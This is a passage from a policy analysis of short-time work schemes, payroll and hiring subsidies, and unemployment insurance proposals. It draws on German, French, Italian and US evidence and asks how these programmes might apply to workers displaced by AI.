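A job that lasts only as long as the subsidy may still be worth saving, because workers lose far more from a layoff when unemployment is high. If short-time work delays the layoff until the recovery, the worker may avoid much of that extra loss. The delay helps far less if the job market is just as weak when the payments stop.

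Belgium used short-time work more than any other European country in the Great Recession, but with weaker results. Bermúdez-Barrezueta, Cockx and Bijnens (2025) found in *The Impact of Short-Time Work during the Great Recession* that the scheme clearly reduced hours per worker but had no statistically significant effect on employment at the average firm that used it. Employment gains were concentrated among small manufacturers, which are more likely to run short of cash. This matches the French result, and both suggest that short-time work saves jobs mainly at firms that couldn't otherwise pay their staff.

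### The pandemic and its windfalls

The pandemic was the largest test of short-time work and probably the most favorable one, since the cause was plainly temporary. Kagerl matched German firms that used short-time work (Kurzarbeit) with similar firms in the same narrow industry that did not. Employment had followed the same path in both groups before the pandemic. In the year they used the scheme, the Kurzarbeit firms had 3 to 4 percent more employees than the others.

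That lead disappeared quickly once firms left the scheme, as in Italy. Fewer people left these firms while the payments lasted, and more left afterwards. Most of the later departures were voluntary, though some were layoffs. Kagerl suggests employees may have seen short hours as a sign that their firm was in trouble. Alternatively, some may have delayed a job change they would have made anyway until hiring picked up.

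Unlike in the financial crisis, firms that used Kurzarbeit in the pandemic also tended to be less productive than other firms and to pay similar workers less. Their workers had a smaller employer wage premium to lose, so the state was protecting jobs that would, on average, have been easier than usual to replace.

Kagerl calculates that Kurzarbeit saved up to 500,000 jobs in 2020 and supported 8.75 million, so it saved at most about one in 17 of the jobs it supported. Many of the supported workers lost only some of their hours, and the total work lost was equivalent to 3.7 million jobs. By that measure, the scheme saved at most one job in seven. Some firms that received the money told surveyors that the pandemic had not hurt them or reduced their revenue.

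The scheme cost about €22.1 billion that year, according to a Federal Audit Office figure that Brinkmann and colleagues cite. That comes to at least €44,000 for each job saved. The net cost was lower, because the state would otherwise have paid unemployment benefits to some of those workers, and because people who kept most of their pay kept spending, which protected jobs elsewhere.

In *Evaluation of COVID-19 Short-time Work*, Angel, Böhs and colleagues (2025) estimate that one-third of the jobs Austria subsidized between March 2020 and June 2022 would have survived without the money, a much smaller windfall. They also find that people who kept their jobs through the scheme did better in the labor market afterwards than comparable people who became unemployed.

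Austria's scheme is unlikely to have been so much better than Germany's, and the gap may come from what counts as a saved job. The rise in American unemployment in early 2020 suggests that, without support, many firms would have laid people off for a few weeks or months. Most of the Americans laid off then were soon back at work. Short-time work saved a great many jobs if each such layoff counts as a lost job, but far fewer if researchers measure a firm's employment over the whole year. For a worker, the benefit is probably somewhere between the two, because a short layoff is unpleasant but seldom ruins a career.

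### Doubling the limit from 6 to 12 months

Governments often respond to a long slump by letting firms stay on short-time work for longer. In December 2012, the German government, worried about the euro crisis, raised its limit from six months to 12. Nobody had publicly suggested the change until late November, a few days earlier, and this timing allowed Brinkmann and colleagues to measure the effect of the extra months.

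Firms that started short-time work in the spring of 2012 had used up their six months just before the limit rose to a year, while firms that started slightly later were still on the scheme and could stay for the full year. Neither group could have planned for this, so comparing firms on either side of the cutoff should show the effect of the longer limit.

A year after their firm started short-time work, workers with the longer limit were 2.8 percentage points more likely to be at the same firm. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of almost 9, so this estimate alone doesn't rule out a useful effect. Their chance of having a job at any firm in that first year was only 0.3 points higher. That estimate is more precise, and a gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely. The researchers found no effect on employment over the following three years either.

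Wages did change, growing up to 5.9 percentage points more at firms with the longer limit, and the difference lasted for several years. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that firms whose subsidy ran out avoided layoffs by holding down wages. Firms laid off fewer people where they held wages down more. The extra subsidy thus went largely to the pay of workers who would have kept their jobs anyway. Those workers benefited, but a government could raise pay more directly.

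The same mechanism might explain why the scheme saved more jobs in Italy, where national bargaining makes wages much harder to adjust.

The records also confirm that firms used the scheme for people who were likely to stay. Workers whose predicted chance of still being at the firm a year later was 10 percentage points higher were 4.9 points more likely to be on short-time work. Simple comparisons between workers on and off the scheme suggested that it raised employment by up to 8 points, but much of that difference probably came from this selection. Brinkmann and colleagues also looked at workers who could not receive the benefit because they had passed the state retirement age. When a firm started short-time work, these workers were just as likely to stay employed there as slightly younger colleagues who could receive it. People that close to retirement may have unusual reasons for staying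 or leaving, so this test is weak evidence about workers aged 40.

The euro crisis never caused the German recession that the government feared, and a long hiring boom followed. Few firms needed the second six months to survive. The 2012 result therefore shows that extending short-time work into a recovery mostly wastes money, but it is much weaker evidence about what an extension would do in a continuing slump.

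### When the work doesn't come back

The closest thing to a test of Kurzarbeit in a lasting slump is the 1990s crisis after German reunification, when much of East German industry collapsed. *Short-time Work and Unemployment* (Schäper, Wrohlich and Zinn, 2026) uses a yearly survey that has followed German households since 1984. It matches people who went onto short hours, and people who became unemployed, with similar people who did neither, and tracks them all for years.

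After the financial crisis and the pandemic, short-time work had no significant effect on workers' later employment, hours or wages. If the scheme had trapped people in bad firms, their wages should eventually have fallen behind. After German reunification, short-time work did lasting harm, though less than unemployment did.

The worse outcomes of unemployed workers do not by themselves justify short-time work in a permanent downturn. Firms choose the workers they are most likely to keep, so people on short hours may have had better prospects from the start than those whom firms let go, and a survey can only partly correct for this. The comparison also assumes that a worker on short hours would otherwise have been jobless, which the German evidence from other years suggests was often untrue.

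Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter (2026) report in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* ("tackle the transformation instead of extending Kurzarbeit") that about 6 percent of German firms that used Kurzarbeit between 2009 and 2018 stayed on it for the maximum time allowed. Firms typically shrank by about 5 percent while on the scheme. Those that left early regained the lost staff within a year, but those that reached the limit went on shrinking. Most of the workers these firms lost moved to other employers, and no more of them became unemployed than at firms that had left early.

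The three economists, who work at the IAB, the Federal Employment Agency's research institute, take this as a sign that long use of short-time work delays job moves that workers would make anyway. The firms that reached the limit were presumably in worse trouble to begin with, so the comparison can't show that the extra months caused the delay, but it does show that those workers had other jobs to go to.

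Theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. Giupponi and two colleagues, cited by the IAB economists, argue that short-time work suits temporary shocks and that ordinary unemployment insurance suits structural ones. In Hallmann's model of the German labor market, as Kagerl describes it, workers at the peak of their careers gain most from short-time work, but the scheme may have no effect in a recession caused by structural change. In another model, by Cooper, Meyer and Schott, short-time work saved German jobs in 2009 and 2010 but reduced output afterwards, because workers stayed where they were less productive.

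### Germany's 24-month limit

Germany has spent the past two years arguing over whether its downturn is temporary or permanent. At the end of 2024 the government doubled the limit on short-time work benefits from 12 months to 24, until the end of 2025. In September 2024, 268,000 people, or 0.8 percent of employees, were on short hours, and 82 percent of them worked in manufacturing, according to the labor ministry's draft of that extension, *Dritte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, 2024). A year later the ministry proposed keeping the 24-month limit for another year. It argued that without the extension, trained workers would become unemployed and firms would have to recruit and train new ones when the work returned.

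Fitzenberger and colleagues objected that this assumes the work will return. German industry had high energy costs, it had lost much of its technological lead over Chinese competitors, and its output had been falling for years. They expected industrial employment to fall by 132,000 in 2025 and by another 74,000 in 2026. They thought a longer limit would prop up businesses that could not survive and keep workers away from employers who needed them. They admit that economists can be sure only afterwards what kind of shock they faced. Two of the three also wrote studies that the advice relies on, though these are among the best available on Kurzarbeit.

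Unions and employers also disagreed about the extension. The union federation DGB argued that it would let firms plan ahead and keep valuable know-how. The employers' federation BDA opposed it in *Kurzarbeitergeld löst keine strukturellen Probleme* (2025) ("short-time pay solves no structural problems"), pointing out that the unemployment insurance fund, which pays for the scheme, had long since used up its reserves. The employers' opposition is telling because their firms receive the subsidy, although they also pay half of the contributions to the fund.

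The government went ahead. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025) keeps the 24-month limit until December 31, 2026, and the limit is 12 months again from January 1, 2027. The employment agency's instructions to staff (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2025) apply the 12-month limit even to firms that have not used all of their 24 months, so a firm that has already had 12 months or more will get nothing further from then on. The government could still change this at short notice. It adopted the last extension two weeks before the previous one ran out.

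Later developments support the IAB's diagnosis. The institute's September forecast (IAB, 2026) projects that the German economy will grow by 1.2 percent in 2026 while the number of people in work falls by 210,000. Almost all new jobs are in public services, education and health, and industrial employment is still shrinking. Part of the fall in employment comes from an aging population, but the available workforce is forecast to shrink by only 70,000 this year.

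According to the notice *Verlängerung der Höchstbezugsdauer von Kurzarbeitsentschädigung um sechs Monate* (2025), the Swiss government could keep its 18-month limit on short-time work benefits, rather than return to the usual 12 months, only if official forecasts showed no recovery in the labor market over the next 12 months. The condition makes sense if the aim is relief, since people need more help in a long slump. If the aim is labor hoarding, it is backwards, because it helps firms keep workers longer when there is least reason to expect a recovery.

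### Short-time work for jobs exposed to AI

There are two main arguments for using short-time work against AI displacement. The first is that when AI reduces the hours a job requires without eliminating the job, firms can spread the remaining hours among all their workers. The second is that shorter hours give workers time to retrain while they still have an employer. Saxony's economy minister, Dirk Panter, made the second argument when the government extended the 24-month limit. In a statement from the Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Wirtschaft, he said the extension would create time for training and named artificial intelligence as one reason workers need it.

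Suppose ten claims processors earn $50,000 each and AI permanently takes over a fifth of their work. The insurer can lay off two of them or cut everyone's hours by a fifth, and either saves $100,000 a year. The table compares the results over four years. It assumes that the two laid-off workers are out of work for six months, draw ordinary unemployment benefits and then find jobs at $40,000, and that the government replaces 60 percent of the pay lost to shorter hours.

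| Over four years | Two layoffs | Shorter hours for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay lost | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| Covered by the government | $20,000 | $240,000 |
| Left for workers to bear | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Loss for each worker affected | $50,000 | $16,000 |

Shorter hours spread the loss, and losing $16,000 is much easier to bear than losing $50,000. The ten workers would also have a free day each week, which many people would value. But the government pays 12 times as much as it would with layoffs, and the workers as a group still lose more because the time that AI has freed goes unused. Layoffs would reduce total pay as much as shorter hours only if neither of the two laid-off workers found any work for four years. If AI made other jobs that scarce, sharing the remaining work would look far more attractive, but it would then be a permanent policy on working time, which a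 temporary subsidy could not support.

The insurer wouldn't qualify under the current German rules, because its loss of work isn't temporary and it has lost no customers. TAA's test of falling sales would have excluded it too. Even if a government wrote new rules to include it, the money would go to the wrong kind of firm. The French and Belgian subsidies saved jobs at firms whose revenue had collapsed or which were short of cash. An insurer that processes the same number of claims with fewer people is likely to have more cash than before. It could afford to keep any staff it wants without help, and a subsidy that covers part of the cost won't persuade it to keep the others for long.

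Short-time work is easier to justify for a few months while a firm is still finding out what its AI system can do. A claims department, for example, may turn out to need more people than its managers expected. In terms of the machine builder's calculation, the chance that the firm will need the worker again may be well above 5 percent a month during a trial, then fall close to zero once the system works. The support would have to end early, and officials would have to judge whether a trial was still going on.

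Workers on short hours have rarely received training. In the summer and autumn of 2020, only 5 percent of German workers on Kurzarbeit, and 10 percent of the firms using it, used the idle time for vocational training, according to surveys that Fitzenberger and colleagues cite. The pandemic made courses hard to run, but it can't be the only reason. From early 2022 to mid-2024, the government refunded part of the social insurance contributions of firms that trained workers on short hours, but few firms took the offer.

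Firms have little reason to retrain workers during the hours they cut. They adjust hours from month to month, so a worker may have to return in the middle of a course. A firm that expects its old work back doesn't need its staff to learn new skills, and a firm that expects the work to be gone for good would be paying to train people for its competitors. The claims processor's employer might teach her to check the AI system's decisions, but it would be unlikely to train her as a nurse.

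Fitzenberger and colleagues propose requiring training, or at least rewarding it more, once a firm has been on the scheme for about six months. They would also make firms bear more of the cost the longer they stay, and have heavy users pay higher contributions later, which is known as experience rating. During the pandemic, France and Spain were better than Germany at combining short hours with training, and Spain also gave these workers an incentive to move to another employer. Nobody has yet reliably measured whether rules like these work.

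Germany has two instruments for firms that have permanently lost work. One is a short-time benefit for companies that are restructuring, which Kagerl describes as tiny compared with the main scheme. The other, introduced in April 2024, pays an allowance that, according to a Bundestag paper, helps firms with structural problems keep employees while they train. The training allowance suits office workers exposed to AI better than Kurzarbeit does, because it doesn't depend on the old work returning. But it works only for people whose current employer has another job for them.

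Delay itself could also harm workers. Short-time work helped in 2009 and 2020 partly because workers who later left their firms did so in a better job market. If AI spreads to more office jobs each year, a claims processor who spends 2027 on short hours may face more competition for fewer suitable openings when she looks for work in 2028. She would also be a year older, which makes retraining a little harder.

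These results may carry over even less well to the United States. Kagerl cites research by Balleer and colleagues suggesting that short-time work does more in countries where firing people is expensive. American employers can lay people off cheaply and call them back, as they did with most TAA recipients in the late 1970s, and unemployment benefits cover part of the wait. Because American offices are laying off so few people at present, a subsidy for keeping staff would also go largely to jobs that aren't in danger. It wouldn't help graduates looking for a first job and might make firms even slower to hire them.

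The German government has begun to look for ways to move workers before their jobs end. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a bill that would let people try out a job at another firm for up to four weeks, or six in exceptional cases, without resigning from their current one (Knauth 2026, *Beschäftigte sollen leichter neue Jobs erproben können*). In the labor ministry's example, a mechatronics technician at a coal mine spends four weeks with a company that builds solar and wind parks. The government wanted parliament to finish work on the bill by the end of November. A trial costs little and comes before the worker has spent any time unemployed, so her wage offers have not yet begun to fall. The claims processor could use a trial to find out whether a hospital's admissions office would hire her and whether that office was buying the same software.

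## Paying employers to keep or hire workers

Short-time work pays only for hours that a firm has cut. In 2020 Congress created a much broader subsidy, the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which covered a small firm's whole payroll whether or not it had cut anything. By mid-2021 the program had lent about $800 billion, and the government later forgave almost all of it.

### How the Paycheck Protection Program worked

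In most industries, a firm with up to 500 employees could borrow ten weeks of payroll, to a maximum of $10 million. Banks made the loans and the Small Business Administration guaranteed them. To have the loan forgiven, a firm had to spend at least 60 percent of it on payroll and the rest on costs such as rent and utilities. It also had to keep its headcount and hold wages at 75 percent or more of their old level. Congress loosened these conditions in June 2020, letting firms that had cut staff still qualify if they rehired by the end of the year or showed that lockdowns had made rehiring impossible.

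*The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that firms employing 94 percent of eligible workers took a loan. Because so few small firms went without one, the researchers compared firms on either side of the program's size limit. Weekly records from the payroll company ADP show that employment fell at similar rates at firms with 401–500 workers and firms with 501–600 until the loans began. About a month later, employment had fallen roughly 4 percent less at the smaller firms, but the gap had closed by September.

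Some firms below the limit didn't borrow, and some above it qualified on other grounds. In *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata* (2022), the same team puts take-up at about 81 percent just below the limit and 27 percent above it. After adjusting for industry and state, they find a gap in employment of 2 to 5 percent at its peak. The effect of actually getting a loan is therefore

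$$\frac{\text{gap in employment}}{\text{gap in take-up}} = \frac{2\% \text{ to } 5\%}{0.81 - 0.27} \approx 4\% \text{ to } 9\%$$

Other economists have found both smaller and larger effects. Hubbard and Strain's preferred estimate is similar, a peak gain of about 3.5 percent, but they found no effect when they compared only firms near the limit. Most of the larger estimates come from comparing firms that borrowed early with firms that borrowed later.

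### What each saved job cost

Firms near the 500-worker limit received little of the money, and very small firms were more likely to run out of cash. For firms with fewer than 50 workers, Autor and colleagues compared early and late borrowers and found that a loan raised employment by about 12 percent after five weeks. About two-thirds of that increase came from firms that would otherwise have shut, at least temporarily. The table shows the results for the 2020 loans with and without this larger effect for small firms. A job-year is one job lasting one year.

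| 2020 loans, $510 billion | Same effect at all firms | Larger effect at small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Job-years saved | 1.98 million | 3.0 million |
| Cost per job-year | $258,000 | $169,000 |
| Paid to workers who would have lost their jobs | $115 billion | $175 billion |
| Share of the money | 23% | 34% |

The average saved job paid only about $58,200 a year, including benefits. Saving it cost much more because the loans also covered workers who would have kept their jobs anyway. For example, a firm with 100 workers who each cost $45,000 a year would get a loan of about $865,000, which is ten weeks' pay for all of them. If the loan saved six of the 100 jobs at first and that number fell steadily to zero over 14 months, it would save 3.5 job-years at nearly $250,000 each.

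The rest of the money went to owners, shareholders, landlords and suppliers, and about 72 percent of the total ended up with the richest fifth of households. The $258,000 figure may be too low, because it assumes that the effect lasted until June 2021, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect after July 2020. Dalton (2022), in *Putting the Paycheck Protection Program into Perspective*, matched more than 3 million loans to wage records and found somewhat better results. He estimates that the program spent $12,000 to $19,000 per month of employment saved, or $144,000 to $228,000 a year, and that about 43 percent of the money went to keeping up wages.

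Timing mattered as well as targeting. In 2021 Congress reserved most of a new round of loans for firms with fewer than 300 workers and large revenue losses. Autor and colleagues found no sign that these loans raised employment, perhaps because the recovery was already well under way. They think Congress was right to put speed first in 2020, because the United States had no system for checking which small firms needed help. Canada, which had better systems, initially paid its wage subsidy only to firms whose revenue had fallen by 30 percent.

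### Aid to firms hurt by trade

The pandemic was a temporary shock. The closest American program for a lasting one is Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms, which Congress created in 1962 alongside the program for workers. A firm had to show that imports had contributed to its falling sales and job losses. It then wrote a recovery plan with one of 11 regional centers, and the government paid part of the cost, up to $75,000. The money went to consultants, not to the firm, to improve things like marketing, websites and production methods.

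GAO evaluated the program in 2012, when its budget was $15.8 million a year. Sales at about 570 participating firms were 5 to 6 percent higher after they joined, allowing for market growth and other conditions. GAO found no significant effect on employment, although 71 percent of the 117 participants surveyed said the program had helped them keep workers.

None of this shows how much the program itself helped. GAO had no comparison group of firms outside the program, and firms qualified only after their sales had fallen, so some recovery was likely anyway, as it is for workers who enter training after a bad year. A more favorable 1998 Urban Institute study found gains in sales, employment and survival among firms that got help with their plans, compared with firms that qualified but did not get that help. However, the firms that went ahead may have had better managers or more cash. The government's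 annual reports also show good results, but officials stopped monitoring firms that left without completing a plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms*.

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund used to support only people who had already lost their jobs. In April 2026 the European Parliament voted by 566 to 67 to extend it to workers at imminent risk of losing their jobs because their employer is restructuring. The Brussels Times' *EU expands globalisation fund to aid workers before redundancies hit* reports that EU governments have since approved the change. The fund's purposes include adjustment to new technology, so layoffs caused by AI could in principle qualify.

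The fund pays for training, certificates, job-search help and careers advice, according to EUbusiness' *Provisional agreement to support EU workers under imminent job loss risk*. It doesn't pay employers to keep workers. Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves agreement reached with EU Council on new amendments* gives a limit of €4 million per claim for workers not yet laid off, which would be €8,000 each for a group of 500. Governments have 14 weeks to apply after a company announces its layoffs. The extension to workers not yet laid off is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

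### Outbidding software

If AI has taken over a worker's job for good, a retention subsidy will keep her employed only if it exceeds what the firm would save by letting her go.

Suppose software that can do the claims processor's job costs $10,000 a year. Her salary is $50,000, and she costs the insurer about $71,000 with benefits, using the ratio of total compensation to wages in Autor and colleagues' calculations. Replacing her would save $61,000 a year. A loan on the PPP's terms would give the insurer ten weeks of her cost, about $13,700, which is less than three months of that saving. To keep her in the job permanently, the government would have to pay the insurer $61,000 every year, and more if the software got cheaper. Paying her the $50,000 salary directly would cost the government less and leave her free to take another job.

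The subsidy can be smaller if the software is only slightly cheaper than the claims processor. A payment of $5,000 might then be enough, but officials would have to identify the jobs it would save. If they paid $5,000 for every claims processor in the country and one in ten would otherwise have been replaced that year, each saved job would cost $50,000. A revenue test like Canada's or a sales test like TAA's would exclude an insurer that automates.

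Like short-time work, a retention subsidy can slow workers' moves to other jobs, which does more harm when the old job isn't coming back. It also can't reach a graduate whom the insurer never hired, though a hiring credit can.

### France's credit for very small firms

The best evidence on hiring credits comes from France. On December 4, 2008, the government announced that firms with fewer than ten employees would pay lower social contributions, a payroll tax, on low-wage workers hired before the end of 2009. The credit, known as *zéro charges*, cut the cost of a minimum-wage worker by 12 percent, or at most €2,400 over a year. It shrank as pay rose, reaching zero at 1.6 times the minimum wage. Employers claimed it with a one-page form and did not have to increase their headcount.

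Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits*, compared firms with 6 to 10 workers, which could claim a hiring credit, with slightly larger firms that couldn't. Firms couldn't shrink to qualify because eligibility depended on their headcount before the credit's surprise announcement. The two groups had grown at similar rates in earlier years, but in 2009 employment grew about 0.8 percentage points faster at the eligible firms. The gap appeared within three months, and nearly all of it was in low-wage jobs. The paper also compared local labor markets where small firms had hired many low-wage workers with those where they had hired few, and again found that the credit raised employment.

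The cost per job follows from a short calculation. The eligible firms in this comparison had about 647,000 jobs, so growth of 0.8 percent comes to roughly 5,200 extra jobs. In November 2009 the credit cost €3.6 million for these firms, or about €700 a month for each extra job, a quarter of what an average job cost. The government saved about the same amount on unemployment and other benefits, so the net cost was close to zero. (One of the three economists, Carcillo, worked for the finance ministry when it introduced the credit.)

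Most of the subsidized hires would have happened without the credit. About 24 percent of eligible firms used it, and it covered 26 percent of their workers. That suggests around 40,000 subsidized jobs in the group, so only about one in eight existed because of the credit. The credit was still a bargain because it averaged only about €90 a month per subsidized job.

Cahuc and colleagues then estimated a model of the labor market to see what other versions would have cost. The table gives the yearly cost of each extra job as a percentage of the wage, before subtracting any savings on benefits.

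| Who can claim | One-year surprise credit | Permanent credit |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of firms | 25% | 97% |
| All firms, wages fixed | 26% | 103% |
| All firms, wages adjust | 26% | 217% |

Firms constantly replace workers who leave, so a permanent hiring credit eventually pays for nearly all of these replacements, most of which would have happened anyway. If every firm can claim the credit, employers also compete harder for workers, and higher wages absorb much of the subsidy. By contrast, opening a one-year credit to all firms hardly raises the cost.

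### What American states learned

American states have tried many hiring credits, most of them permanent. Neumark and Grijalva, in *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*, compared job growth in states that adopted credits with growth elsewhere, adjusting for each state's mix of industries. Three kinds of credit seemed to increase job growth, especially in the Great Recession: those for hiring unemployed people, those that pay out even when a firm owes no tax, and those that let the state take the money back if the firm doesn't create the jobs.

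Some credits raised hiring much more than employment. This suggests churning, in which firms let some workers go and collect the credit for hiring others. The study didn't measure windfalls. States may also adopt credits for reasons related to how their job markets are doing, and the statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this.

Neumark's estimates of the cost per job created this way range from $9,100 to $75,000, according to the Public Policy Institute of California. He proposed a permanent credit that takes effect only in downturns, but the French economists warn on the economics website VoxEU that permanent credits create jobs at very high cost even when they operate only in slowdowns.

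A more selective program, the California Competes Tax Credit, has had better results. PPIC's *A Hiring Incentive That Works* found that firms awarded the credit increased their employment and payroll in the state by as much as 30 percent within three years, and it estimated benefits of up to $5.66 for every dollar spent. Both are upper figures, and some of the growth in California might otherwise have happened in another state.

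### A credit for a first office job

A graduate hired as an insurance company trainee at a hypothetical salary of $45,000 would cost the company about $64,000 a year with benefits. A credit California offered around the time of the Great Recession paid at most $3,000 per worker, about 5 percent of that cost. Matching France's 12 percent would take about $7,700, though the French credit would have excluded most jobs at this pay.

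Whether $7,700 is enough depends on how much of the trainee's work AI can do. If her first year is worth $58,000 to the insurer, the credit more than covers the gap. If AI handles the routine claims that trainees used to learn on, and her first year is worth only $30,000, no credit of the usual size comes close to covering it.

Employers also hire trainees for the work they will be able to do later. An insurer that stops hiring them will eventually run short of experienced staff. But a trained worker can leave for a competitor, so each insurer would rather the others did the training. This is the best argument for a subsidy, because it applies even if AI has made trainees unprofitable in their first year.

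The cost is hard to predict. If one in eight subsidized hires were extra, as in France, a $7,700 credit would cost about $62,000 per extra job, almost as much as employing the trainee. But a larger credit should persuade more employers. If extra hires rose in proportion to the credit, each would cost about $16,000, or roughly a quarter of the cost of employing the trainee, as in France. Cahuc and colleagues would expect the cost to be higher for better-paid workers and larger firms, where hiring responds less to cost. The government would also save less than in France, since American graduates who have never worked usually draw no unemployment benefits.

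A government could reduce windfalls by paying only firms whose headcount grows. But an insurer shrinking from 1,000 employees to 900 would then get nothing for hiring trainees, and entry-level jobs may be disappearing fastest at such firms. Counting only entry-level staff would fix this, but a firm could then relabel an existing job as a trainee post or replace a 45-year-old claims processor with a subsidized 23-year-old.

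France denied its hiring credit to firms that had recently laid someone off from the same job, and Cahuc and colleagues found no increase in layoffs. The American evidence of churning is less reassuring, so a credit for first jobs would need both the French rule and the power to reclaim payments.

A hiring credit that covers every occupation is less likely than a retention subsidy to slow workers' moves into other jobs. A credit limited to occupations exposed to AI would draw graduates toward the jobs most likely to disappear.

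How long the credit should last depends on why hiring has weakened. Palagashvili notes that hiring in many highly exposed occupations began to fall before the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that AI is not the only cause. If much of the weakness is temporary, a surprise credit lasting a year or so could help several hundred thousand graduates into work at a reasonable cost. If AI has permanently reduced the value of beginners, the credit would have to be permanent too, and in the French simulations each extra job cost one to two times the wage.

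Tying the money to training would at least leave the graduate with skills when the subsidy ended. A bill from April would give employers a refundable payroll tax credit toward the wages of registered apprentices and their mentors (Office of Senator Young, 2026). Paying for the mentor's time makes sense in an office where AI does the beginner's tasks, because someone still has to teach the beginner the work AI can't do.

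## Extending these programs to millions displaced by AI

Most proposals for AI displacement published in 2025 and 2026 would pay workers rather than employers. They build on unemployment insurance, wage insurance and TAA's support for training, but on a scale no economist has evaluated. According to Hyman and colleagues, fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for RTAA, so a version open to every claimant would cover more than 300 times as many people.

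### What the proposals would pay, and to whom

The economist Robert Litan has been proposing forms of wage insurance since 1986. His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026) describes a new scheme for workers displaced by AI and estimates its cost. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brookings, 2005), which he wrote with Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren, proposed covering everyone who permanently lost a full-time job, whatever the cause. The plan would have replaced half of their lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year for two years, which is twice RTAA's later maximum.

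Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act the same month. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the bill would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary widely by state, and let benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. It would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the unemployment system, such as gig workers. People displaced by technological change could draw "Transition Wages" for up to 26 more weeks while they retrained. Democrats did not have a Senate majority in October, so the bill is unlikely to pass.

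Horwitz and Moller (2026), writing for the center-left think tank Third Way, propose an *AI Disruption Plan* with a national minimum for unemployment benefits and federal wage insurance. The unemployment benefits would go to workers whatever the cause of the layoff. The wage insurance would go to people above a certain age, which the plan leaves open, who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI, so it would bring back TAA's problem of proving the cause.

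In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez suggests letting workers choose between their state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or worker center, which would pay benefits, match people with jobs and arrange retraining. TAA's history gives this some support, because unions filed most of its petitions and nonunion workers often hadn't heard of it. But only about one American worker in ten now belongs to a union, so most claims processors displaced by AI would be dealing with an unfamiliar organization.

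Among AI companies, Anthropic (2026) has published the most detailed proposals, which it ties to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent unemployment, the government would fund wage insurance, training linked to employers, and tax credits for firms that move staff into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. At around 10 percent, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer, and monthly payments would go to people who had used up their benefits and to new entrants who had searched for some time without finding a job. The plan would therefore reach graduates whom wage insurance can't help. Anthropic acknowledges that the Canadian and German evidence on wage insurance is less encouraging than the American. The company also has a commercial interest in remedies that let companies go on buying AI.

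Other companies have said less about what displaced workers would receive. Google endorsed eight bipartisan proposals, mainly on training and labor market data, according to *Economic Stabilizers* in the newsletter The Job. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. RAISE US founder Gina Raimondo told Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that her organization has $500 million to help workers change jobs. That is a one-time sum of about $310 for each of the 1.6 million office workers whom AI would displace in one year under the severe scenario discussed earlier.

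| Plan | Who qualifies | What it pays | How long | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings (2005) | Anyone permanently displaced from a full-time job who takes lower pay | Half the loss, up to $10,000 a year | 2 years | About $25 per worker a year |
| Wyden's bill | Unemployed people, including gig workers; extra for those displaced by technology | Unemployment benefits, an allowance, pay during retraining | Up to 52 weeks, plus up to 26 | A separate tax on data centers |
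| Horwitz and Moller | Unemployed people; older workers who take lower pay because of AI | Minimum benefit; part of the wage gap | Longer when layoffs rise; wage insurance temporary | Taxes on investment income |
| Hertel-Fernandez | Workers who choose a union-run fund | Benefits, job matching, retraining | Follows unemployment insurance | Payroll contributions and federal subsidies |
| Anthropic | Depends on the unemployment rate | Capped wage insurance, then longer benefits and basic payments | Longer as unemployment rises | Government; possible new taxes in the worst case |

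### The case for plain unemployment insurance

Some economists think most of these additions are a mistake. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* uses radiologists as an example. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training them, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have helped the wrong people. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state and pays whoever turns out to need it.

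The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (2026) also puts ordinary unemployment insurance first and would raise benefits, pay them for longer and standardize eligibility. It warns that an AI-only program would depend on renewal by Congress, and TAA closed to new workers because Congress did not renew it. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) starts from the same uncertainty but concludes that it is no excuse for not helping workers now. The two positions are compatible, since better unemployment insurance would be useful even if AI displaced very few workers.

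Unemployment insurance could also handle the flow of new claims. Weekly claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million in 2020, far above the previous record of 695,000, according to NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). States struggled badly with that surge, but 1.6 million displaced workers a year would add only about 31,000 claims a week, or 15 percent, to the present level. By contrast, the Labor Department would have needed to approve about 12 times as many TAA petitions as it did to cover them.

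Unemployment benefits may run out before workers leaving a shrinking occupation find a new job. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out that the search may take longer than six months, especially for workers who need a new credential first. Benefits replace about half of the old wage, up to a cap, so professionals lose a larger share of their income. Unlike wage insurance, they do nothing for someone whose new job pays less.

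Many people who qualify for benefits don't claim them, which Monroe attributes to confusing rules and a complicated application. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) thinks the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment program is health insurance, because workers who lose an employer's plan must either buy private insurance or keep the old plan and pay the employer's share as well as their own. An extra 26 weeks of benefits would be worth much less to a family that spent most of the money on premiums.

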